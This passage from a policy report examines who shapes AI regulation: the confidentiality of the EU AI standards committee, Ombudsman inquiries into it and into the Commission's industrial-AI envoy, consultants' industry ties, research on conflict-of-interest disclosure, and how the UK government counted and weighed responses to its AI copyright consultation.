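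The work is confidential until the public enquiry. Under CEN and CENELEC's internal rules, members may not pass working documents to outsiders. Only members and a few officials can open the online platform that holds the membership list and meeting minutes. Under a code of conduct that participants hear at the start of every meeting, they may not reveal who supplied information, or whom that person works for, without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to bring more people into the committee's work, but the newsletter carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

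The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) cites personal data and copyright as reasons for keeping the minutes and the list of participants private. Standards bodies sell finished standards, so a freely circulated draft could reduce their sales. That is a fair reason to protect the draft text, but a weak one for withholding an agenda. As for personal data, the committee could publish the names of participating organisations without naming individuals.

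The Commission also pointed out, correctly, that anyone can apply to a national body, take part and see the documents, but this route suits people whose employers pay for their time. According to the Commission's own evaluation, the consumer, environmental and trade union organisations that the EU funds to take part in standard-setting complain of long procedures, high costs and uneven participation at national level. Experts enter the committee through the national bodies, which also cast the votes, so a group absent from them starts at a disadvantage.

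People outside the committee cannot be sure who is on it, because the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies, 16 percent from academia and 9 percent from civil society. The Commission replied in January 2025 that there were more than 200 registered experts, but agreed that industry had the majority. But in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It based this on a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

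The difference probably comes more from how the experts were counted than from the committee itself. Corporate Europe Observatory's list missed at least 57 people. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered its questionnaire, whose results are on the closed platform, and it gave no breakdown by country. "Independents" may include freelance consultants, whom the campaign group would have counted with the companies. A headcount also doesn't show who does the writing, since an expert who attends two meetings a year counts as much as one who drafts every week.

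Industry shares leadership of the committee's work with other groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and ETUC about €366,000 for all their work on standards, including AI. In February 2024 the committee held a plenary at Microsoft's office in Dublin, which Corporate Europe Observatory raised as a possible conflict of interest. The Commission replied that the national body chooses the venue and that a university had hosted the next plenary.

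### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered in August that the department concerned did not receive the agendas and minutes, and that it neither held nor had access to documents showing the affiliations. Yet by the Commission's own account, five AI Office officials can log in to the platform where the committee uploads the minutes after each meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask the Commission to reconsider, so the case left open an important question for access law, which is whether an institution "holds" a document that its staff can open on someone else's system.

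By then the group had complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, including balanced membership, declarations of interest from consultants, and published minutes. She opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, sent the Commission 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including the list of members with their affiliations.

One of the Ombudsman's questions was about the Commission's statement in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content that the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with two judgments of the Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must subject the bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so people should have free access to them even though the standards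 bodies sell them.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. It said that seven officials follow the committee as observers, and that in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and sent back criticisms. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard for quality management, because "risk" in that standard means risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. This is good evidence that the Commission checks the substance of the standards. But a company could still get a weak rule past such a check if the rule was only just within the law, and outsiders would never see the stronger version that the committee had rejected.

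The Commission conceded little on secrecy. It argued that the 2024 judgment applies only to standards whose references it has already published, because drafts have no legal effect. It concluded that the judgment creates no overriding public interest in releasing drafts, agendas or minutes, and that it would have to refuse access to them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission is right about the judgment's scope, but its conclusion doesn't follow, because a judgment about finished standards leaves open whether the public has some other strong interest in knowing who wrote them. The European Ombudsman made much the same point in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, and asked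 for a meeting to find out whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies.

The Commission also rejected the comparison with its expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and under such a rule AI developers could not help write the standards. This is an obstacle to copying the whole set of rules, but it does not prevent publishing the standards experts' affiliations. On this, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

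The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to promote openness in the standards bodies, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

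Corporate Europe Observatory therefore lost on the main point but won some support on secrecy. The outcome also reflects the limits of the Ombudsman's powers, since she can investigate the Commission but not CEN and CENELEC, the private bodies that keep the documents. A change in the law could do more. The Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*), and Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish affiliations and minutes.

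### Commenting is not the same as taking part

The EU invited a wide range of people to comment on the code, and anyone can comment on a finished draft standard. But a written comment usually reaches the drafters once, after they have settled most of the text, and the sender may never learn what they thought of it. The developers in the code's workshops could hear the chairs' objections, answer them, and return with a new proposal at the next meeting. Rights groups could not do this, and without minutes they didn't know which arguments to answer.

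The standards committee has the opposite arrangement. A trade union's expert can sit in the working group, argue over the wording and read the minutes, but she can't show the drafts to the workers the standards will affect or tell them which company opposed her. Civil society has better access to the people drafting the standards than it had to those drafting the code, but the public has worse access to the text.

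Membership of the committee does not guarantee a part in writing the standards either. The standards are badly late, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed them up, aiming to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of "already-active experts" that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. At the committee's plenary in Copenhagen a month later, the Commission stressed the urgency of the standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. Using a small group that knows the drafts well is a sensible way to save time, but an expert whom a consumer group had only just managed to recruit could join the committee and comment on those drafts, with little chance of helping to write them.

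## Who counts as an interested party

Whether companies have a majority on the standards committee may depend on how one counts the freelance consultants. How to count them depends on who pays them and what those clients want from the standard.

A participant is an interested party if it, whoever pays it, or whoever it speaks for would be better off under one of the options the government is considering than under another. The difference must be larger than it would be for an ordinary member of the public, since everyone has some stake in AI law. The difference can be in money, legal duties, or a role such as collecting royalties.

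A conflict of interest is narrower than an interest, since it arises only when someone owes others independent judgement and has an interest that could distort it. A developer that asks for lighter legal duties has an interest but no conflict, because nobody expects neutral advice from it. An official who works on those duties while owning shares in the developer has a conflict.

### Degrees of interest

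A firm that the rule will bind usually has the largest and most visible interest. Quillmere, the invented AI developer, would have to pay for the outside safety tests it opposes, and anyone who sees its name on a letter can guess this.

A trade association's interest comes from its members, who may disagree. If some members develop AI models and others build tools on those models, the association has to take sides or say little when a government asks which group should have a legal duty. Its submission may not mention the disagreement, or that the position came from the few large members who attend its meetings.

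Groups that rely on outside funders are harder to judge, because their funding suggests a different interest from their name. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half the funding of ACT | The App Association, which represents small app developers. Google backs the Connected Commerce Council, which represents small businesses. The small firms may well agree with the funders, since many depend on the funders' app stores or advertising. Officials still need to know about the funding, because a view that fifty start-ups each reached independently is better evidence than a funder's view that fifty start-ups signed.

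Consultants have interests through their clients, whose names they often keep secret, and their own interests can conflict with their clients'. A consultancy that sells advice on complying with the AI Act earns more if the Act is complicated, while its clients may want the Act to be simple.

An adviser may also have a financial interest in the outcome. The British government asked Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, to write its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. He recommended making the country's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. The plan came out in January 2025, while the government was still consulting on that question. Investors in AI start-ups gain if training data is cheap, although a stake spread over many young companies is a weaker incentive than one large holding. Clifford's business was public knowledge, but his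 recommendation reached ministers outside the consultation, so a count of responses would not include it.

Authors and publishers are interested parties too, and they don't all want the same thing. India's proposed licence would stop them from withholding their work from AI training and pay them royalties through a central body. According to Mondaq, associations of rights holders would form that body, and its members would mainly be the existing copyright societies. A society might therefore support the licence because it would handle the royalties, while some of the authors it represents would rather withhold their work.

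Wanting a particular policy is not the same as having a conflict of interest, though campaign groups do have donors to keep and a reputation to build. Tobacco and nicotine manufacturers complained that an anti-smoking network had a conflict of interest in a European Commission contract on tobacco control because it wanted to prevent smoking. The European Ombudsman was satisfied that the Commission had properly assessed the network and found no conflict.

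A group's funding doesn't determine what it will say. CDT, a digital-rights group, takes donations from technology companies but opposed the change to the EU code's discrimination clause that Google and Microsoft had asked for.

### NASSCOM's seat on the copyright committee

NASSCOM had a seat on DPIIT's eight-member copyright committee and an obvious interest in the committee's recommendations. When the committee backed mandatory royalties, NASSCOM dissented, calling them a "tax on innovation", according to The Hindu's *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). NASSCOM wanted developers to be free to mine content that is openly available online unless the publisher had reserved it. The committee replied that small creators may not have the means to enforce such an opt-out. Storyboard18 reported that the IT ministry, which also had a seat, supported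 the committee's model.

Readers of the working paper can learn what NASSCOM asked for, why, and how the committee answered. Participants in the EU code process never received that much information about the developers' separate workshops.

The evidence on who else was represented is weaker. Mondaq's summary lists no organisation of authors or publishers among the members. It does list lawyers, but a lawyer's interests depend on her clients, and readers can't tell from the word "lawyer" whether those are, for example, film studios or AI companies.

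It is also hard to tell which of its members NASSCOM was speaking for. They range from start-ups and Indian IT service companies to the Indian arms of foreign technology groups. The committee proposed royalties based on a share of an AI system's worldwide revenue, including for systems already trained. That would cost a company that sells its own models far more than one that mostly installs other companies' software.

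If India adopts the licence, interested parties would also help to set the royalty rate. A government-appointed committee that includes representatives of the AI developers and the body that collects the royalties would fix the rate every three years.

The Hindu also had a stake in the story. It belongs to an association of news publishers that is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in the Delhi High Court, and it disclosed this in a single clause of the article.

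### The consultants who helped run the EU code

The AI Office hired three consultants for the EU's code of practice: the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that all three had ties to developers of general-purpose models. Earlier reports had said that Wavestone advised companies on complying with the AI Act but had no such developers as clients.

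Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Wavestone also worked with Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year for access to task forces on EU policy and a say in the think tank's research priorities.

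Wavestone's tie is the most direct, since it earns money when companies adopt a product that runs on a general-purpose model. At the published rates, the five companies would pay CEPS between €75,000 and €150,000 a year in total. Their say in research priorities may matter more than the money, because it can affect which questions the think tank studies.

None of the three wrote the code. Insiders told the campaign groups that the consultants handled communications, prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. The work on comments gave them the most influence, because drafters with hundreds of comments to read will rely on a summary, and whoever writes it decides how much space each objection gets.

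The Commission had asked bidders to state whether they had a conflict of interest, but it is unclear how the three answered. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the groups that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. He still thought the ties could be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consortium had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy. Intellera, CEPS and the Commission did not respond before the groups published.

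In June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). As Kroet reported, they argued in the complaint that the Commission should reject any consultancy with a vested commercial interest. The outcome of the complaint is unclear.

Two older cases suggest how it might have gone. The European Ombudsman (2020) examined a contract the Commission had awarded to the asset manager BlackRock for a study on bringing environmental and social goals into EU banking rules. The Ombudsman at the time, Emily O'Reilly, had concerns about the company's offer but found no maladministration. She thought the Commission could have checked more thoroughly, but she mainly blamed the EU's procurement rules and warned officials against "a tick box approach" to such contracts.

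In the other case, the Commission hired a competition consultancy to study merger policy, then ended the contract during an inquiry by the European Ombudsman (2023) because people might have seen the result as biased. The Commission can therefore act on appearances alone. It could fairly say the cases differ, because the merger consultancy was writing the study itself, whereas the code's consultants mostly organised other people's work.

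### The EU's envoy for industrial AI

In early June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of the German industrial group Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He is unpaid, serves until 31 March 2027, advises von der Leyen and Virkkunen, and will write a report with recommendations. The Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* lists his subjects, including data centres, chips, large language models and how innovation fits with EU law.

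Snabe's position differs from NASSCOM's because he owes the Commission independent advice. The Commission's rules require commissioners to ensure that a special adviser's outside activities don't conflict with the role. The EU's staff rules, which also cover special advisers, bar officials from handling matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence.

Four campaign groups wrote to the Commission on 10 June asking it to withdraw the AI Envoy's appointment (The Good Lobby, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy*, 2026). The table shows the interests they listed alongside the Commission's announcement.

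| Role or holding | Link to the envoy's subjects | The Commission's announcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chairman of Siemens' supervisory board | Siemens has a large stake in industrial AI | Does not require him to leave |
| Google Cloud advisory board | Cloud computing and AI models | He suspends his membership |
| C3.ai board, and shares worth over $4 million | AI software | He suspends his membership; no mention of the shares |
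| Bloom Energy board, and shares | On-site power for data centres | No mention |
| Temasek board | The fund invests in Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba | No mention |

He may have stepped back from more than two boards, since Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) mentions "several". The Commission also announced safeguards for when he leaves the post and could return to industry. According to Cuomo's *The EU does not view the activities of the newly appointed special* (2026), the Commission does not regard his Siemens role as a problem.

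Siemens is the hardest of these interests to dismiss. The groups wrote that the company had lobbied to take "sectoral AI" (AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as machinery) out of the AI Act. The amendments of July 2026 changed the machinery law. Snabe can't have influenced that as envoy, because Parliament and the Council had settled the text by mid-May, but his report could influence what the Commission proposes next. German company law also obliges him, as a member of the supervisory board, to act in Siemens' interest. Suspending a board seat can temporarily lift such a duty, but he is keeping his seat at Siemens.

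The Good Lobby argued that suspending a board seat doesn't end the financial ties either. That is true of shares, which gain or lose value whether or not their owner attends meetings. Working without pay doesn't change his outside interests.

The Commission mainly argued that he has expertise it could not readily find among its own staff. Many people with his knowledge of industrial AI do work in industry. But the Commission could have heard him as the chairman of Siemens, as it hears other executives, without making him its adviser. It could also have announced which subjects he would stay out of.

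Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns, according to *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The campaign groups had received no reply when the Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September. One of them, Transparency International EU, described it as an inquiry into the appointment in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). However, the Ombudsman at first only asked the Commission to remedy its failure to answer the June letter, according to *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (MLex, 2026). A case page published on 12 November, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (European Ombudsman, 2026), concerns the substantive question of whether the Commission followed its own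 rules on conflicts of interest.

### Is declaring an interest enough?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest. Students estimated the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance, and they earned more for accurate estimates. Other students, who could study the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. When the adviser had a conflict of interest, only some estimators were told how the adviser was paid.

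Advisers who earned more when estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when estimates were high suggested about $20 if the estimator didn't know about the conflict of interest, and about $24 if the estimator did. Estimators who knew marked the advice down by almost $3 more than those who didn't, but the advice was $4 higher, so disclosure left them with worse estimates and their advisers with more money.

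The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. They may also have felt that the estimators, once warned, had to look after themselves. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, found support for the second explanation. People judged biased advice more acceptable if the adviser had disclosed the conflict.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person being advised. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow their advice, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

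Other experiments found that disclosure can help. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and so gave better advice. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure can reduce bias when advisers work under a strong norm of putting the client first.

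An official reading submissions is better placed to judge biased advice than the students with the jar. She hears from several sides, has weeks to check figures, and decides without the lobbyist in the room. She expects a developer to argue its own case, so a declaration gives the developer little new licence to exaggerate. The experiments apply better to an envoy, who advises the President directly and is supposed to be impartial. If an envoy held shares in an AI company, declaring them would probably not protect the President from slanted advice, but selling them would remove the incentive they create. The 2014 result suggests that if candidates had to declare their holdings publicly before an appointment, some would sell them first.

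### What a usable declaration would contain

The British copyright consultation asked for no details that would reveal a respondent's funders. On the EU's portal, readers can use an organisation's lobby register number to find a list of its main funders only if it registered as non-commercial.

Suppose Quillmere funds Brightyard, a fictional start-up association that also opposes outside safety tests. A useful declaration from Brightyard would state that Quillmere provided 45 percent of its income last year. The share matters more than the funder's name, because an association can lose a funder that provides 2 percent of its income without much harm. The declaration would also state that Brightyard asked its 300 members for their views, 12 replied and seven of those opposed the tests. An official could then treat the submission as the view of one large developer and a few start-ups.

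A consultancy would list the clients that the rule would affect. If a contract forbade it from naming a client, it could write "a developer of general-purpose models" and give the share of its income that comes from that client. Individual advisers would also list any shares they own and board seats they hold. An illustrator writing on her own behalf could instead tick a box to confirm that nobody had paid her to respond.

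The declaration should also state who drafted the text. If Quillmere's lawyers wrote Brightyard's submission, officials should not count it as independent support for Quillmere's own letter. If Google and Microsoft had declared who wrote the identical passages in their papers on the EU code, the governments could have told whether they were reading two opinions or one.

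## Counting and weighing responses in the UK copyright consultation

More than 3,000 responses to the UK consultation on copyright and AI repeated or adapted template text that interested organisations had distributed, so officials also had to work out how many separate opinions the responses represented.

The consultation was about text and data mining, in which software copies and analyses large amounts of material to find patterns. Developers do this when they train AI models. UK law allows it without the rights holder's permission only for non-commercial research. The government wanted rights holders to control their work and be able to charge for it. It also wanted developers to have easy, lawful access to large amounts of material and to be more open about what they used. The table shows how the 10,112 people and organisations that used the online form divided between the consultation's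 four options, according to the UK Government's progress statement of December 2025.

| Option | What it would do | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Leave copyright law as it is | 7% |
| 1 | Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| 2 | Let developers mine copyright works for any purpose | 0.5% |
| 3 | Let them do so unless the rights holder opts out, with transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% |

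The other 1.5 percent stated no preference. About 8,900 respondents therefore wanted compulsory licensing, and about 300 wanted what the government wanted.

These percentages leave out the roughly 1,400 people and organisations that responded by email. The government said in December that the emails generally expressed the same sentiments. But when it included them in its March 2026 report, support for leaving the law alone rose from 7 to 10 percent, while support for the opt-out stayed at 3 percent. If the new figures cover all 11,520 responses, roughly 30 percent of the emails must have backed no change, compared with 7 percent of online responses. Perhaps organisations that had prepared a paper found it easier to email it.

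The difference between options 0 and 1 is also smaller than it looks, because many respondents who chose compulsory licensing were content with copyright law itself and mainly wanted transparency rules to help them enforce it.

The government had promised that people would read every response without using AI or other automated tools. About eighty officials at the Intellectual Property Office read the responses and noted the themes in each answer and whether it was broadly positive or negative. Other staff checked that they did this consistently. The officials' notes also showed which views went together. For example, people who wanted licensing often also wanted developers to disclose their training data.

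### What the 88 percent measures

The 88 percent describes only people who chose to respond, so it can't be used to estimate what the public thinks. A novelist who fears that a chatbot will imitate her books has a good reason to respond, while a dentist whose software might improve slightly if training data were cheaper has probably never heard of the consultation. The government acknowledged that the AI users who responded might not reflect all the sectors that use AI.

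In December the government said the result "partly reflects the large response" from individual creators and the creative industries, and that most technology respondents favoured one of the two exceptions. Both statements are fair, but neither shows that the majority was wrong. Creators own the works that developers would have been free to use, so their views are more relevant than those of a random member of the public. One widely used template argued that an opt-out would "disproportionately harm small creators", because they are the least likely to reserve their rights. If that is the objection, it matters that many small creators made it.

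Some creators also thought the government had tilted the consultation towards its preference. In *UK government wants to give in to Google*, the London Freelance Branch of the National Union of Journalists complained that the consultation paper steered respondents to option 3. The branch called the exercise a sham after 13 January 2025, when the government published Matt Clifford's AI plan. If officials did try to steer respondents, they failed, which makes the 3 percent support for option 3 look even worse for the government.

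The template responses had the opposite effect, but they don't account for the result. The government put them at just under a third of all responses. If there were 3,800 of them, all submitted through the online form and all backing licensing, removing them would lower support for licensing from 88 to about 81 percent.

Officials still had to decide how much weight to give template responses. Each copy repeats the same argument but comes from another person who cared enough to send it. The government recorded each copy as a separate response, which is reasonable for measuring how many people object but much less useful for judging whether the objection is correct.

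Trade associations have the opposite problem, since one response can represent hundreds of companies. techUK, which represents the technology industry, told the government that some of its members supported the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" for keeping the country competitive, a position that a single tick in a box can't express. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39 percent of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks to do so. That was one response out of 11,520, but officials could learn more about the licensing market from it than from many letters.

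Even a large company's position can be hard to classify. In its March report, the government listed Google among the supporters of a modified option 3, but Tech Monitor's *OpenAI, Google challenge UK AI copyright strategy* had reported that it opposed the government's approach. Either description is defensible, because Google wanted to keep a choice for rights holders while changing other parts of the proposal. Only about 300 online respondents supported the opt-out, so a few dozen classification decisions like this could change its share noticeably.

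Opponents of the opt-out also disagreed with each other. Several developers of large models expected opting out to become so easy that the exception would have little practical effect, while many creators expected it to be so difficult that developers could go on using nearly everything. OpenAI had a separate worry that it would have to check its training data for newly reserved works before every training run. Together these groups made a large number of objections, but satisfying the developers would have made the creators angrier. Counting responses also could not settle which prediction was right, because that depends on how well the opt-out tools work and who would use them. The government concluded that the effects were difficult to forecast.

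### One set of responses, counted three ways

Suppose an invented consultation offers only two options, compulsory licensing and an opt-out, and receives 1,000 responses.

| Who responded | Responses | For licensing | For the opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual creators | 900 | 880 | 20 |
| Creative organisations | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Technology companies | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Universities and libraries | 10 | 3 | 7 |
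| Total | 1,000 | 925 | 75 |

Counted by head, licensing wins with 92.5 percent.

If officials count only organisations, they drop the 900 individuals and have 100 responses left, of which 45 are for licensing and 55 for the opt-out. The majority therefore shifts from licensing to the opt-out. This method avoids the problem of template responses, but it ignores every self-employed illustrator and gives a union with 10,000 members the same weight as a three-person start-up.

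Officials could instead give the creative industries, technology and research equal weight as three sectors. Licensing is supported by 97 percent of creative responses, 16 percent of technology responses and 30 percent of research responses. The average is 48 percent, so the opt-out would win narrowly. Under this weighting, ten universities and libraries would have as much influence as 940 creators and creative organisations.

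The sector result also depends on how officials define the sectors. If they combine research and technology, 11 of the 60 responses in that sector favour licensing, or 18 percent, and average support for licensing across the two sectors rises to 58 percent. Splitting the creative industries into music, publishing and visual art would probably raise the average further. An official who had seen the responses before choosing the sectors could choose them to get either result.

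The December figures don't allow the same calculation for the real consultation, because the government described each sector's views only in words such as "most". The technology side was clearly small in number of respondents. The two exceptions together had about 350 supporters on the online form.

### Meetings before and after the deadline

Officials' meetings on AI and copyright were divided much more evenly than the responses. In March 2025 Lord Vallance, a minister, gave Parliament estimates for October 2024 to February 2025, which appear in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials at the technology department (DSIT), the Intellectual Property Office and the culture department had met the creative industries 41 times, AI companies 34 times and both together 17 times. In January and February, when the consultation was open, AI companies had 20 meetings and the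 creative industries had 17.

This is close to counting by sector. It makes sense if officials meet to learn how each industry works, since an industry that sends ten times as many letters doesn't need ten times as many meetings. But the number of meetings doesn't show what anyone said, and Vallance added that the government does not routinely publish minutes of meetings with officials.

Ministers brought the two sides together after the consultation closed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, chaired the first talks in July 2025. The talks were meant to cover "the impacts, opportunities, and common ground" in the debate, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A third roundtable followed in September, by which time Liz Kendall had replaced Kyle. The government also held meetings for members of both houses of Parliament.

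Four technical working groups, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and support for creators, then met for the first time between 24 November and 4 December. They had more than 50 members from music, publishing, film, games, research and AI development. A minister, Ian Murray, said the groups included some independent creators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Copyright* (2026). Individuals had sent a large share of the consultation responses, so they were probably much less prominent in the groups. The groups started late, less than four months before the government's deadline for reporting to Parliament.

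Journalists paid more attention to ministers' own meetings with technology companies. In *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms*, Stacey and Milmo (2025) found for the Guardian that Kyle met people from or close to the industry 28 times in six months, nearly 70 percent more often than his predecessor. *Revealed*, by the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale, counted 161 meetings between July and December 2024. That total covers far more people: 90 meetings were between ministers and executives of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 47 were between senior officials and the same companies, and 24 were between ministers and two lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition.

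Kyle's meetings continued while the consultation was open. He had 15 between January and March 2025 with executives or representatives of seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025).

In *Peter Kyle's speech at Google Cloud Summit London*, Kyle refused to apologise for meeting technology companies and said "that is the job". He said he had met them around twice a week, though 28 meetings in six months is closer to once a week. He also pointed out that he met the creative sector, regulators and the families of victims of social media.

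He has a point, since a technology secretary needs to meet technology companies to do the job well. Many of the meetings were probably not about copyright. Officials at his department met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025). The recorded subjects included "AI opportunities and technology in government". But a company that meets officials this often has many chances to mention copyright in passing.

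A fair comparison would also need to include the culture department's meetings, since film studios, publishers and musicians usually go there first. Its published records (DCMS, 2025) are as brief as the EU's meeting lists. The entry for Nandy's meeting with Netflix on 1 April 2025 mentions the industrial strategy and the government's plan for the creative industries, but does not show whether AI training came up.

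Access requests have filled a few of the gaps. Democracy for Sale obtained documents showing that, weeks after the July 2024 election, the government invited Google's AI chief to "sense check" its new AI policy. After another request, the technology department partly released its papers on five of Kyle's meetings between July and September 2024 (DSIT, *FOI2025-00300*, 2025). They include briefings and notes of his meetings with Microsoft and with Nick Clegg, then of Meta. None of the annexes listed in the department's response is about the meeting with Amazon.

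Those meetings took place before the consultation opened in December, by which time ministers had already chosen a preferred option. Papers from the period of the meetings are therefore the most useful for finding out where that preference came from. A company that met ministers in the summer could try to influence their choice, while a rights holder who answered the consultation could only respond to it.

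Political advisers don't have to declare their meetings with companies, so these can leave no public record. Varun Chandra, business adviser to the then prime minister, Keir Starmer, had 16 private meetings with large American technology companies in a year, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. They discussed subjects including AI regulation and data centres. The public learned of the meetings from the Guardian.

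### Whether outsiders can check the count

The government does not appear to have published the full set of responses. Its March report quotes dozens of organisations by name, which is more than India's IT ministry provided, but officials chose the quotations.

Many respondents published their own submissions. Maher reported on a range of them for Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, while officials were still reviewing responses. Google (2025) released its full response, in which it called clear direction on data mining exceptions "vital". It also welcomed the government's reaction to Clifford's plan, using one part of the government's policy to argue about another. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) came out five weeks after the deadline. The House of Commons science committee had asked both companies for their responses after they declined to give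 evidence in person.

Outsiders can use published responses to piece together what the large organisations wanted. They can't do this for the thousands of individuals who responded, or for companies that chose not to publish, so they can't recount the responses by organisation or check how officials classified them. Without identifying any individual, officials could release a spreadsheet that lists each respondent's sector, type and preferred option, and marks the responses that came from a template.

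### From the House of Lords to the March 2026 report

While officials were reading the responses, Beeban Kidron, a film-maker who sits in the House of Lords, tried to use a data bill to make AI companies disclose what copyright material they used. Peers added transparency duties to the bill on 12 May 2025, according to a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief. Complete Music Update's *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025) reports that the government blocked Kidron's attempts.

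The dispute ended in a compromise, which became sections 135 to 137 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Section 135 required the government to publish an economic impact assessment of all four options. Section 136 required a report with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and section 137 required a progress statement in the meantime. The assessment and the report were due by 18 March 2026 and had to consider individuals and small businesses as well as large companies. The sections created duties only for the government, not for AI developers as Kidron had wanted, but they did stop ministers from shelving the consultation.

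Ministers had begun to retreat before then. In October 2025 Nandy told the Commons that if a copyright regime didn't work for creatives, "we will not do it", according to Westminster Brief. A month later Kendall said she and Nandy were "resetting the discussion". In January 2026 the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee put the consultation totals to both of them at a hearing (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026).

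The government published the report and the impact assessment in March 2026. In the report, it treated majorities differently from one question to the next. Most respondents opposed the opt-out, and the government dropped its preference for that option. Most also wanted compulsory disclosure of training sources, but the government proposed only to develop "best practice" with industry, which is nearer to what technology companies had asked for. UK law protects computer-generated works that have no human author. Most people who answered the question about this protection wanted it removed, and the government proposed to remove it because it had no evidence that the protection was still useful.

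The last case suggests how officials combined numbers with evidence. On computer-generated works, the majority faced little opposition and no strong evidence on the other side. On disclosure, an organised industry argued that detailed duties would be disproportionate, and the majority got much less of what it wanted. The size of the majority clearly didn't decide the matter, which isn't necessarily wrong, since the cost of a duty is a legitimate consideration.

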